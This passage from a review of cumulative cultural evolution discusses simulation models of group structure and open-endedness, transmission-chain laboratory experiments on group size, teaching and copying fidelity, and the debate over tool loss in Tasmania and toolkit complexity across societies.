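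By this reasoning, two isolated groups of 100 would have at most half as many tools between them as one group of 200, and at most an eighth as many combinations. But the calculation assumes that living in one large group does not make people's inventions more alike. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, argued that it does, and that a population can run out of different things to combine.

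The simulation has 600 people, who live in one group or in 5, 10 or 60 equal groups. Technology is a branching tree. People start with nothing and can invent either A or B. Anyone who has A can develop it into AA or AB, anyone who has B can develop it into BA or BB, and so on without end. An item's complexity is its level on the tree, so ABA has a complexity of 3.

In each time step, every person has a 0.5 percent chance of improving on their most complex item. They then copy items from other members of their group. A copying error can leave the learner with a simpler version, and errors are more likely with complex items because each level has a 20 percent chance of being lost. Each person also has a 1 percent chance of spending the next time step in another group, where they can share what they know and learn from others.

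Small groups have trouble keeping complex items. The chance of copying an item of complexity 10 exactly is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If ten people each try once, the chance that all of them fail is 32 percent, and with 60 people it is about one in a thousand.

Large groups can instead be limited by lost variety. If someone in a group of 600 invents A, the others copy it and build on it, so nobody explores what might have come from an alternative, B. Whether this matters depends on how much variety invention requires. To build on an item of complexity *C*, a person in the model needs at least C^r different items. At *r* = 1, the simpler items on the same branch are enough. At higher *r*, people also need items from other branches, which they can get only if someone else has explored them.

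| *r* | Items needed to build on one of complexity 10 | Where complexity was highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | one group of 600 |
| 1.3 | 20 | five groups of 120 |
| 1.6 | 40 | ten groups of 60 |

These results come from 30 simulations per case, each lasting 300 time steps. Sixty groups of ten never did best, because they could not keep complex items long enough to benefit from their isolation. With ten groups and *r* = 1.6, raising the chance of a visit from 1 percent to 10 percent lowered complexity because the groups became too similar.

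In a single group with *r* = 1.3, a small rate of copying errors helped people reach greater complexity than they would have without errors. Someone who tries to learn ABA but learns only A may then invent AA, which the group would not otherwise have explored. At *r* = 1.6, errors did not produce enough variety to make up for the lack of separate groups. More accurate copying can therefore slow accumulation in a group where everyone sees everything, although it still helps small groups that struggle to keep what they have.

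#### How much variety does invention need?

The advantage of separate groups depends on *r*, whose value Derex and colleagues chose without measuring it in any real technology. They give reasons to think that variety matters. Medieval shipbuilders mounted rudders on hinges based on the iron hinges of large castle and cathedral doors. An analysis of 17.9 million academic papers found that those with unusual combinations of earlier work were more likely to have a high impact. This evidence supports a value above 1 but is too weak to tell 1.1 from 1.6, and the best number of groups is different for those two values.

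The model also requires each inventor to know all the necessary items. A team whose members know different branches could pool their knowledge, which would reduce the need for separate groups. But groups can be separated by field as well as by geography. Physicists and biologists can read each other's journals but mostly work on different questions. Physicists' discoveries about nuclear spin in the 1940s later led to magnetic resonance imaging in medicine.

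The history of the board game Go offers some indirect support. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that after World War II, openings were most varied when players belonged to many small communities, and became less varied as players joined fewer, larger ones. But much else about the game changed over the same period, and more varied openings are not necessarily better. Laboratory experiments with partly connected groups test the idea more directly.

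In Derex and colleagues' model, fewer visits led to greater complexity in the end, but it took longer to develop. A population that needs results soon might therefore do better with more contact than the level that eventually produces the greatest complexity. Derex and colleagues also cite another model in which intermediate contact works best because technology affects how many people a region can support.

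### When the problems stop growing

The tree in Derex and colleagues' model has no upper limit, so there is always something more complex to invent and a reason to want it. Winters and Charbonneau dropped this assumption. They modeled societies whose culture and problems are both strings of zeros and ones. In their model, solutions can become as good as the problems allow, and then they stop improving.

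A society's resources in each time step depend on the length of both strings and on how well they match:

R = (length of problems × match) − (length of culture × (1 − match))

The match between problems and culture runs from 0 to 1. A society with ten-digit problems and a perfectly matching culture gets ten units of resources. If it doubles the length of its culture without changing its problems, the extra digits solve nothing, the best possible match falls to 0.5, and the society loses five units per time step. If problems and culture both grow to 20 digits and match perfectly, the society gets 20 units, so lasting growth requires more problems as well as more solutions.

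Each unit of resources allows one proposed change, to either the culture or the problems. A selective society usually adopts a change only if it improves the match between the two, while an unselective one adopts nearly every change. Societies can be selective about their culture, their problems or both.

A society that accepts only improvements stops changing once its culture matches its problem perfectly, because no change can improve the match. To grow, it has to take on a problem that it cannot yet solve. Adding an eleventh digit to the problems in the example lowers resources from 10 units to about 9, and they rise to 11 only after the culture matches the longer problem. This is why Winters and Charbonneau found that growth needs some randomness along with strong selection.

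The simulations started with strings of two digits and a reserve of 100 units, and about 98 percent ended because the society ran out of resources. Societies that adopted almost every change all collapsed. Those that rejected nearly every change that didn't improve the match survived longest on average, but most stayed at around 11 digits. Growth was most likely between these extremes, and it accelerated once it began because a society with more resources could try more changes.

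The 98 percent figure is an average over all the settings that Winters and Charbonneau tried, many of which made survival nearly impossible, so it does not estimate how often real societies fail. They also assumed that every additional problem offers the same amount of resources, that societies divide their efforts evenly between problems and solutions, and that no society can trade with or learn from another. The need for new problems depends less on these choices, because a culture that grows while its problems stay fixed must eventually consume more resources than it provides.

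Winters (2019) reached a similar conclusion with an earlier model in *Escaping optimization traps*. In that model, populations got stuck on well-adapted solutions unless they explored new problems fast enough to keep changing what they were adapting to. Invention by individuals started cumulative culture, and copying within groups helped to keep it going.

#### Accumulation and open-endedness

Researchers call a culture open-ended if it can keep producing new things and becoming more complex over the long term. Accumulation does not guarantee this. In Mesoudi's model, populations accumulate knowledge for generations and then stop. In Winters and Charbonneau's model, most of the more selective societies stop improving once they have solved a few simple problems.

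Morgan and Feldman (2024) argue in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* that open-endedness sets human culture apart. After comparing human culture with animal cultures and with non-genetic inheritance, such as parents' effects on their offspring's development, they concluded that neither cumulative change nor faithful transmission is unique to human culture, so these traits are unlikely to explain its success. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) reports that humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex over time, and that chimpanzees have used tools for thousands of years and perhaps millions. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) also argues that cumulative cultural evolution is not unique to humans.

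If they are right, the ratchet explains less about human uniqueness than Tomasello believed. Other species may have one too, and we would need to explain why their culture stops accumulating. But part of the disagreement is about definitions. Under Dean and colleagues' narrower definition of cumulative culture, a whale song that becomes more complex qualifies only if whales build on earlier changes over many rounds of transmission.

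It is also difficult to show that human culture is open-ended, because any record of it covers a limited time. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price, whom Mesoudi cites, found that the number of papers in many scientific fields doubles every 10 to 15 years, but he expected this growth to level off eventually. Exponential growth and the early part of an S-shaped curve look much the same, so the growth of human knowledge so far fits either an open-ended culture or one still far from its ceiling.

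## Laboratory tests with groups of people

Models of cumulative culture make assumptions about whom people copy and how accurately they copy. Laboratory experiments let researchers observe both and vary how many people each participant can learn from. Many use a transmission chain, in which each participant learns a task from earlier participants and then serves as an example for later ones.

### Generations that last minutes

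*Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* (Caldwell and Millen, 2010) describes an early chain experiment that Jacobs and Campbell ran in 1961. Groups of three people estimated the strength of an illusion of movement. At first, two of the three were working for the experimenters and greatly exaggerated their answers. After every 30 estimates, a newcomer replaced one member, starting with the two who were exaggerating. The exaggeration continued for several generations after they left, but estimates eventually returned to normal.

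In 2008, Caldwell and Millen adapted the method to technology. Ten chains of ten people built paper planes to fly as far as possible, and another ten chains built towers from spaghetti and modeling clay. Later participants did better than earlier ones at both tasks.

A chain of this kind passes through ten generations in about an hour, with only a few people present at any time, so it leaves out much of what the models describe. Nobody can practice for years, and the group can't lose its experts to a run of early deaths. Many participants have probably folded a paper plane before, whereas a young Fuegian had to learn arrow-making from the beginning.

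### Do larger groups do better?

Henrich's equation predicts that a larger pool of learners can sustain harder skills. In 2013, Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested this with a computer game in which 366 male students drew tools. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, the students worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They first watched a video showing how to make a simple arrowhead or a complex fishing net, and then played 15 rounds. Players knew how well others had scored and could look at one other player's design. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) report in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* that only the groups of 8 and 16 improved the arrowhead and kept the net from getting worse.

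Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. The experiment had a large sample, but this dispute weakens it as evidence.

In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues compared chains of one person per generation with chains of five. In their first experiment, newcomers had to reproduce an image with difficult graphics software, and they passed on written instructions along with the result. Only the chains of five improved over ten generations. The second experiment began with people trained to tie a complicated knot. Chains lost the skill faster when each learner had only one person to learn from.

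Kempe and Mesoudi gave 80 students a 100-piece jigsaw puzzle without showing them the finished picture. Each student had 12 minutes and started from scratch, but could look at unfinished puzzles from the previous generation. Five chains had one person per generation, so each newcomer saw one puzzle. The other five had three people per generation, so each newcomer saw three. Over four generations, the average number of connected pieces rose in the chains of three but not in the chains of one. Five chains of each kind are too few to measure the size of this benefit well.

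Caldwell and Millen's 2010 experiment with paper planes gave different results. They put 300 people into chains of ten in which each person could learn from one, two or three others, who correspond to the cultural parents in Enquist and colleagues' model. Flight distances rose significantly with one or two cultural parents but not with three. However, the amount of improvement did not differ reliably between the three conditions, so the experiment shows no benefit from additional cultural parents but does not establish that they do harm.

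In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay, De Kleine and colleagues ran a larger version with 543 students. Some participants studied each plane from the previous generation for 90 seconds, with its flight distance beside it, and then had five minutes to build their own. Others worked alone and built eight planes in a row.

| Who the participants learned from | Chains | Change in average flight distance over eight generations |
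|---|---|---|
| Only themselves | 31 | +1.38 m |
| One cultural parent | 16 | +1.21 m |
| Two cultural parents | 8 | +0.22 m |
| Four cultural parents | 8 | −0.23 m |

Planes improved only when people worked alone or had a single cultural parent. But those with four started with better planes to copy, because the best of four first attempts usually flies farther than a single attempt.

### Why the results disagree

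The experiments differ in whether participants could avoid bad examples. Fay and colleagues point out that in the arrowhead and net game, players could go straight to a successful design. Muthukrishna and colleagues' participants also knew the scores and mostly copied the best person. In the plane experiments, everyone saw the failures as well.

Participants in Caldwell and Millen's experiment may also have had too little time to take in any one design. With three cultural parents, a new person joined the group every minute and 40 seconds, and the planes on display changed just as often. But Fay and colleagues allowed the same time for every plane and still saw no benefit, so a shortage of time cannot be the whole explanation.

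They suggest that participants had too much to keep in mind. Working memory holds about four items, and each plane adds at least three: the design, its flight distance and the way to fold it. As evidence, they report that participants who had seen more planes made ones that resembled the previous generation's less.

Their measure of resemblance weakens this evidence. They rated 1,449 pairs of planes, exactly the number you get by comparing every plane with every plane from the previous generation. Someone who copied the best of four planes perfectly would score high on one comparison and probably low on the other three. Average resemblance could therefore fall as groups grew, even if people in larger groups copied a single plane just as well.

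Tasks also differ in whether people can combine what they learn from others. In a jigsaw puzzle, a corner completed by one neighbor and a patch of sky completed by another always fit the same picture, so a learner can use both. Kempe and Mesoudi note that paper planes, by contrast, have several good designs that may not mix. A plane with the wings of one design and the nose of another can fly worse than either original.

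The difficulty of the task matters too. In Henrich's equation, a chain with one learner per generation improves only if α is less than 0.577β, which would make plane-folding a very easy skill. A larger group would then have no decline to prevent, unlike with the knot. The equation still predicts faster improvement in larger groups, but only if everyone copies the best plane. Fay and colleagues' participants copied good planes more closely than bad ones, but not consistently enough to benefit from the wider choice.

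People may choose better between examples if they meet them one at a time. Fay and colleagues cite experiments in which people invented ways to communicate with a series of partners, one partner at a time. Each person compared one partner's signs with their own and could adopt whichever worked better. Under these conditions, larger populations produced signs that were more effective and easier for newcomers to learn.

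An experiment also directly supports Enquist and colleagues' claim that several cultural parents preserve a trait better than one. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) reviews this experiment, in which participants learned either twice from one person or once from each of two people. Transmission was better with two people. Together with the plane results, this suggests that a second cultural parent helps to preserve information but does not necessarily help people improve on it.

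### Chains compared with people working alone

A chain can improve without producing anything beyond what one person could invent. Fay and colleagues' solo participants improved as much as the best chains, although each of them built eight planes, while each chain member built one. To examine this comparison more closely, Derex and colleagues gave 570 students a computer game about building totem poles.

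Players start with six resources and can combine up to four at a time, which gives 209 possible combinations. A successful combination produces a new item, such as a stone tool, that players can use in later combinations. Four new items raise the number of possible combinations to 1,000. The game records every recipe a player discovers. In the chains, the next person inherited this record but had to remake the items before using them.

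Scores rose from one generation to the next in the chains and were higher in groups of four than in groups of two. But solo players who returned for four 25-minute sessions on separate days did better than chains of four people who had one session each. By the fourth session, the solo players needed 3.2 minutes to rebuild their own earlier items. The fourth person in a chain needed 8.7 minutes, despite having fewer items to rebuild.

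The recipes reached the next player without error, so poor copying of the record cannot explain the gap. Newcomers lacked practice, and the record did not list the combinations that had already failed. Rebuilding took about 20 percent of a session for the second person in a chain and 35 percent for the fourth. If that share kept rising at the same rate, rebuilding would fill the whole session after about a dozen generations, as in Mesoudi's model of acquisition costs. Four generations are too few to show whether the increase would continue, and handing over finished tools instead of recipes would reduce it.

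Derex and colleagues do not conclude that chains fail to model cumulative culture. A solo player given as much time as a whole chain gains far more experience than any member of the chain, and in real life nobody can practice a craft for ten generations. The researchers doubt that any laboratory experiment could test whether a product exceeds what one person could invent in a lifetime.

A more modest test checks whether people produce a design without seeing it first. In *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* (2017), Reindl, Apperly and colleagues first asked children aged four to six to build towers without any example. The towers were low, and no child built one on three legs. Other children could copy a three-legged tower, even without seeing it being built. This shows that some designs children don't invent in one session are still easy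 for them to copy.

### Seeing the product, watching and being taught

The children in that experiment learned by emulation, which means trying to reproduce a result without copying the actions behind it. Imitation means copying the actions as well. Tomasello and others have argued that cumulative culture needs imitation or teaching, because emulation loses too much information.

In Caldwell and Millen's 2009 experiment with paper planes, chains of participants improved even when they saw only finished planes. But most of a paper plane's folds are visible once it is finished, so watching someone make it may add little. Wasielewski (2014), in *Imitation Is Necessary for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in an Unfamiliar, Opaque Task*, had groups build devices from reeds and clay to support weight. In this less familiar task, where it is harder to tell from the finished object how it was made,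 her results suggested that imitation was important.

These tasks differ in too many ways to show that complexity explains the contrast. Lucas, Kings and colleagues therefore ran the same experiment with two kinds of tool (*The value of teaching increases with tool complexity in cumulative cultural evolution*, 2020). Participants built either a floating container from waterproof paper or a carrier from 30 pipe cleaners, trying to make it hold as many marbles as possible. The folds in a paper container are easy to see, but the fuzz on pipe cleaners hides how they join. In a pilot study, people could copy the paper containers by looking at them but needed the maker's help to copy the pipe-cleaner carriers accurately.

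The main experiment had 600 people in 60 chains of ten, plus 24 people who each built ten tools alone. In a third of the chains, participants could inspect the two latest tools. In another third, they watched earlier participants at work, and in the rest, earlier participants advised them without touching the materials. From the third person in each chain onward, everyone had seven minutes to learn from others. Those who inspected tools or received advice had two minutes before building and all five minutes of building, while those who watched had six minutes before building and one during it.

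Paper containers improved at about the same rate in all conditions. Pipe-cleaner carriers improved faster with teaching than with imitation. Teaching's estimated advantage over emulation was about two-thirds as large, and the data were also compatible with no advantage. Participants who learned by imitation may have been at a disadvantage because they could not watch the older of their two examples being built from start to finish.

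Teaching had a clearer effect on whether people kept good designs. After a very successful carrier, the next ones usually held fewer marbles, partly because a high score is hard to repeat. The drop was smaller with teaching than with either other method. Lucas and colleagues also cite experiments in which people needed teaching to copy a complex knot but not a simple one, and in which teaching reduced the loss of skill in making stone tools.

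They argue that simple tools could have accumulated improvements before people taught one another, and that increasingly complex tools then made teaching worthwhile. Their results are consistent with this order of events but cannot establish it. The results do show that the same way of learning can be good enough for one tool and poor for another.

The two tools also differed in variety. By the tenth generation, most paper containers had become similar flat-bottomed trays, even though the chains had no contact with one another. Pipe-cleaner carriers from different chains were no more alike than at the start, so someone could still have combined different designs.

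### Partly connected groups

Contact between people can reduce such variety, as it does in Derex, Perreault and Boyd's model of separate groups. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd tested the idea by comparing fully and partly connected groups of people, all the same size, on a computer task.

In the fully connected groups, people learned from whoever was most successful, and the range of solutions shrank drastically. The partly connected groups kept more variety and developed complex solutions that no fully connected group found. But the best solutions in this task required results from different lines of work, so the task rewarded variety by design, much as the model does. The experiment shows that real people copy successful group members closely enough for the group to lose useful alternatives.

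The totem game shows a milder drawback of working side by side. In groups of two, 45 percent of the combinations a player tried were new to the group, compared with 34 percent in groups of four. The fourth person in a chain tried new combinations 39 percent of the time. Players in the larger groups also looked at one another's records far more often, which left them less time for their own experiments.

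Derex and Mesoudi argue in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* that both population size and population structure affect what people have available to learn. The experiments suggest that more contact helps when people are in danger of losing a skill, such as tying a complicated knot, and that less contact can help when a group keeps what it has but everyone is working on the same idea.

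### What counts as a faithful copy

Fay and colleagues rated, on a scale from 0 to 9, how similar two planes looked in photographs. Lucas and colleagues had raters compare both the shapes of two tools and how people had built them. Charbonneau argues that no choice among such measures is neutral, because any two objects are alike in some respects and different in others.

He imagines two archaeologists who compare a learner's pot with the teacher's. One studies how people transported liquids and considers the learner's pot a faithful copy because it has the same shape and material. The other studies decoration and considers it a poor copy because the painted patterns are quite different. Both are right about the feature they study.

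Different measures of fidelity also have different units. A linguist can count the changed letters in a word, while an archaeologist measures the angle of a notch in an arrowhead, and nobody knows how to convert letters into degrees. Charbonneau concludes that researchers currently have no basis for ranking the overall fidelity of humans and other animals on one scale.

Fidelity also varies with the kind of trait. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, compare stories, which change a lot as people retell them, with first names, which parents usually copy unchanged. An average over the two would be a poor measure of how well people copy either.

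Even a single trait can look stable or unstable depending on what researchers record. The review by Derex and colleagues describes a model in which toolmakers cannot see size differences of less than 3 percent. If each copy of a handaxe is off by a random amount within that limit, after 100 copies its size will typically differ from the original by about 17 percent, though no maker would have noticed a change. Someone who recorded only whether people still made handaxes would report perfect copying. In experiments, the error was about 3.4 percent when participants resized images of handaxes. When participants made clay figurines, it was 8 percent for experts and 15 percent for others.

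Charbonneau suggests giving up the single scale and ranking ways of learning by how well they transmit the same trait, then checking whether the ranking holds for other traits and species. Lucas and colleagues' experiment made a small comparison of this kind, and teaching had an advantage with only one of their two tools. Charbonneau expects that the ranking can even reverse. In stoneworking, every piece of stone breaks a little differently, so a learner who copies each blow exactly may ruin the tool. A learner who understands what each stage should achieve and adjusts the blows to achieve it may produce a closer copy of the tool.

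### Copying with trial and error

Some researchers argue that exact copying of behavior makes a tradition fragile. Lucas and colleagues cite a model in which even slight variation in the environment disrupts such copying. When learners also use trial and error, traditions form more easily and better survive rare changes in the environment, because learners who can tell whether an attempt worked can correct both the teacher's mistakes and their own.

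Such correction could greatly improve learners' chances of making the 14-step Fuegian arrow correctly. If they get each step right 95 percent of the time, they have a 49 percent chance of getting the whole arrow right. Noticing and repairing half of their mistakes raises that chance to 70 percent, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 93 percent, even though they copy no more accurately. But this works only if mistakes have visible effects. An archer can see an arrow with a crooked shaft veer off, while a cook may never learn which step in preparing a root removes a slow poison.

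Learners can also improve a method by not copying all of it. Caldwell and Millen describe research in which three- and four-year-olds copied everything an adult did to get a reward out of a box, including actions that served no purpose. Flynn repeated this in 2008 with eight chains of five or six children. The useless actions soon disappeared, and most chains ended with the most efficient method. Children may copy other children less closely than they copy adults, which could partly explain why the results differed.

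*Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes* describes the debate about whether people mainly copy what they observe or reconstruct it from what they already know. In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Olivier Morin argues that a general capacity for faithful imitation is neither necessary nor sufficient for traditions. Acerbi and Mesoudi accept that stable traditions do not always depend on accurate copying, but warn against concluding that copying is always inaccurate.

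Enquist and colleagues' condition that *pn* must exceed 1 still applies when people learn partly by trial and error, because *p* covers any successful attempt to learn from someone, whether or not the learner copied exactly. If people repair their mistakes while learning, *p* rises, and *pn* may exceed 1 without any improvement in copying. A long-lasting tradition is therefore evidence that *pn* is high enough, but not that people copy one another precisely.

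The experiments also do not identify a single level of fidelity above which culture begins to accumulate. Flight distances and similarity ratings do not convert into *p*, Henrich's α or Lewis and Laland's loss rate. Researchers could estimate *p* for one skill by counting how many learners learn to perform it, but the estimate would apply only to that skill and way of learning. They would need comparable estimates for many skills in several species to support the claim that humans crossed a general fidelity threshold and other animals did not.

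## The archaeological and ethnographic record

A craft may take thousands of years to develop or disappear, far longer than any laboratory experiment lasts. Researchers study change on that scale using excavated tools and early written accounts of the tools people used. They have argued most about Tasmania, the case Henrich built his model to explain.

### What disappeared in Tasmania

People reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when a land bridge still connected it to Australia. Rising seas covered the bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago and eventually left a strait about 200 kilometers wide. Henrich reports that the Tasmanians' entire toolkit consisted of about 24 items when Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, throwing clubs and rocks. People across the strait also had spear-throwers, boomerangs, nets and fishing spears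 with several prongs.

The Tasmanians' ancestors were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, but only one for every 15 in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago.

Fish bones show a similar decline. Between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, fish probably supplied about a fifth of the Tasmanians' meat. The bones then became rarer, and by 3,800 years ago they had disappeared from sites across the island. European visitors wrote that the Tasmanians were surprised by how much fish the Europeans caught and disgusted at the thought of eating it.

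The Tasmanians may also have lost the ability to make warm clothing. They hung wallaby skins over their shoulders and spread grease or ochre on bare skin, while their neighbors in southern Australia wore snug possum-skin cloaks. Wear marks on some of the old bone tools suggest that people had used them to make clothing, so the two losses may be connected.

Stone tools, meanwhile, gradually improved: they became smaller and finer, and people made them from stone from farther away. Henrich considers this mixture of gains and losses evidence for his model, in which Tasmania's estimated 800 to 1,000 learners might be enough to maintain simple crafts but too few to maintain the hardest ones.

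The slow pace of the losses fits the model less easily. With 1,000 learners and an α/β ratio of 8, Henrich's equation implies that after 13 generations, or about 330 years, the best maker would be no better than the average maker had been at the start. But bone tools took some 3,500 years to disappear at Rocky Cape. A decline that slow would require a ratio within about 1 percent of the threshold. Andersson and Read suggest that cruder tools are easier to copy, which might help explain the slow pace, because the decline would then slow as the tools got worse.

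### Tierra del Fuego and other islands

Henrich compares the Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who lived ten degrees farther south and also depended on seals, birds and shellfish. The Ona and Yahgan had bows and arrows, several kinds of barbed spear, seal nets, bird snares and sewn clothing. The Yahgan also built durable bark canoes with efficient paddles. If the cold or the available food had made complex tools unnecessary for the Tasmanians, the Ona and Yahgan should have done without them too.

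The Fuegian population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's and had contact with peoples to the north. Fuegian baskets, cradles and clothing resembled those made along the Chilean coast. Yet the Fuegians lacked pottery, fishhooks and spear-throwers, which Henrich suggests may reflect their partial isolation. The comparison is evidence against explaining the technological differences by climate alone, but it does not separate the effects of population size and contact.

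Henrich also uses data from Wendell Oswalt, who counted the tools that foraging peoples used to get food and the parts in each tool. Among 23 peoples, the Tasmanians tied with the Tiwi for last place. The Tiwi were about 5,500 people living on two islands off northern Australia, and they had little contact with the mainland.

Other islanders have lost useful crafts. In 1912, W. H. R. Rivers reported that people in the Torres Islands of Vanuatu had apparently lost the seaworthy canoes in which their ancestors must have arrived. They had only flimsy bamboo catamarans that were no good for fishing. People in the nearby Banks Islands had also stopped making canoes but later began to relearn the craft. Henrich acknowledges that these accounts are not detailed enough to favor a particular model.

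### Did the Tasmanians lose skills or stop needing them?

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up things that were no longer worth the trouble. In 1978, Vanderwal suggested that grease and ochre might protect people from the cold better than clothing did. A year later, Allen argued that people with plenty of seals and mutton-birds were better off without fishing.

Henrich replies that the Fuegians wore clothes and grease together, and fished even though they also had seals. The Tasmanians had apparently made warm clothing during the last ice age. He also asks why they would not have kept some knowledge of fishing for lean seasons. An explanation that covers only fish would not account for the missing barbed spears, nets and boats.

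This answers arguments from climate well, but it does not show that fishing was worthwhile in Tasmania. Andersson and Read point out that shellfish and seals already supplied protein, so fishing may not have been worth the effort. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology*, add that Britain's first farmers ate no seafood even near the coast, although their population seems to have grown dramatically.

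It is also uncertain whether the early Tasmanians fished. Bassett argued that the fish bones in earlier layers came from the stomachs of seals that people had caught. Henrich objects that seal bones remain common in later layers while fish bones disappear. He adds that never developing fishing would be just as puzzling as losing it. Taylor found historical records suggesting that some Tasmanians did eat fish when Europeans arrived. Collard and colleagues see problems with both Bassett's and Taylor's arguments, but conclude that the loss of fishing is not an established fact.

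Chance could also have eliminated some tools. Suppose that eight of ten adults make barbed spears and two make plain ones. If the two happen to teach more children than the other eight, barbed spears could become rare within a generation and later vanish. Henrich answers that chance would be no more likely to eliminate complex tools than simple ones. People can also reinvent tools lost by chance, so if chance were the cause, the excavated record should show tools disappearing and returning. He says it does not.

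### How simple was the Tasmanian toolkit?

Henrich wrote that mainland Aboriginal people had hundreds more tools than the Tasmanians. According to Collard and colleagues, this figure came from the archaeologist Rhys Jones, who had compared the Tasmanians with a rough combined total for several mainland tribes. Collard's team instead used Oswalt's counts of food-getting tools for five Aboriginal peoples.

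| People | Tools | Parts | Parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 | 2.6 |
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 | 4.2 |
| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 | 2.5 |
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 | 1.3 |
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 | 1.4 |

The Tasmanians had somewhat fewer tools than most of the other four peoples, but none of the five had hundreds. Collard and colleagues also see no big difference in the number of parts, which is harder to accept because the Tasmanians and Tiwi each had fewer than half as many parts as any of the other three peoples. Henrich's account would predict this, since both lived on islands with little or no outside contact. But five peoples are too few to establish a pattern, and one of the three with more parts also lived on an island, Groote Eylandt.

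A more serious problem for Henrich is that bone points, which Vaesen and colleagues say are the only artifacts the Tasmanians definitely stopped making, were easy to produce. A person broke a long bone and rubbed the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians still made woven baskets, bark canoes, waterproof shelters and necklaces of pierced shells, which were all harder to produce. If they had enough learners to keep making canoes, they should have had enough to keep making bone points.

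Henrich describes the canoes as crude rafts that women had to pull along while swimming beside them. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, so the two sides disagree about how complex the surviving technology was.

Henrich's explanation could still be right if people used the bone points, which were easy to make, for a difficult craft. Tasmanians would have had less use for the points if they stopped making warm clothes, whether because they had become too bad at it or because they no longer needed the clothes. Clothing seldom survives in the ground, so archaeologists cannot tell from the bone points alone which explanation is correct.

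In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, their 2016 reply to Vaesen and colleagues, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper. They wrote that little in the theory depends on this case, since other case studies, comparisons between societies and laboratory experiments also bear on the theory.

### Comparing toolkits across societies

Larger comparisons also often rely on counts of tools and their parts. Ridley, a science writer, cites a study of Pacific fishing gear in which a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16.

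Kline and Boyd's *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010) used data on ten island populations from around the time of early European contact. Two earlier tests had found no effect of population size, but they used continental peoples whose rates of contact with neighbors were unknown. In Oceania, larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more parts per tool. This remained true when Kline and Boyd allowed for the risk of food shortage and for how thoroughly ethnographers had studied each group. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had an especially large and complex toolkit.

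Ten populations is a small sample, and studies disagree about whether population size predicts the complexity of tools. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read 2012) used data from Oceania, Tasmania and the Arctic to argue against the relationship. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues 2013) found it again in 40 farming and herding societies. Population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent of the variation in the number of parts. The relationship held when the analysis accounted for environmental risk.

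Studies of foragers have given different results. By 2016, Vaesen and colleagues had found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation.

| What the researchers compared | Size of sample | What best explained the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing tools in Oceania | 10 populations | Population size |
| Toolkits of farmers and herders | 40 societies | Population size |
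| Toolkits of foragers worldwide | 20 groups | Risk of food shortage |
| The same foragers, with additional measures | 20 groups | Risk of food shortage and mobility |
| Toolkits of foragers on several continents | 49 groups | Risk of food shortage |
| Tools and techniques in western North America | 85 forager groups | Environmental risk |
| Types of stone point in Texas, 13,000 to 400 years ago | One region over time | Global temperature, as a measure of risk |
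| A change in fishing gear in California, about 950 to 700 years ago | One region over time | Changed costs and benefits of fishing |

Robin Torrence proposed the risk hypothesis in 1989, arguing that people make more specialized tools when failing to get food would be more dangerous. These tools tend to have more parts. A hunter who depends on a few seals to get through the winter has more reason to make an elaborate harpoon than one who has plenty of other food.

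In the study of 49 groups, larger populations had more complex toolkits, but the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for risk and mobility. In the Californian study, people switched from nets to less efficient hooks and lines while their population was shrinking. Henrich's model would predict a slow return to an older, simpler method, but Codding and Jones found a rapid change to a new kind of hook. They concluded that net fishing, which needs several people working together, was no longer worthwhile.

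The evidence is less one-sided than a count of six negative results to two positive ones suggests. Two of the six negative studies used the same 20 groups, and Mark Collard co-wrote four of the six. Even if population size were as closely related to the number of tools among foragers as it is among the 40 food-producing societies, a study of 20 groups would miss the relationship about a third of the time.

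*Risk, mobility or population size?* (Collard, Buchanan and colleagues, 2013) covered 85 groups in western North America, a sample large enough to detect a relationship that strong almost every time. Its result is therefore much harder to dismiss. However, it counted all kinds of tools and techniques, so it did not exactly repeat the studies of food-getting tools.

Risk is probably not a universal cause of changes in complexity either, according to Vaesen and colleagues. They cite a study of foragers in the Pacific Northwest that did not support the risk hypothesis. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020), however, claims that all the data on foragers' tools support the hypothesis and contradict Henrich's kind of model.

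### Why foragers and food producers might differ

*Tool use as adaptation* treats the contrast between foragers and farmers as a sign that how people get their food affects what drives their technology. Foragers may depend more directly on what the local environment provides in a bad season, so risk could influence their tools more. But this does not explain why population size should matter among farmers.

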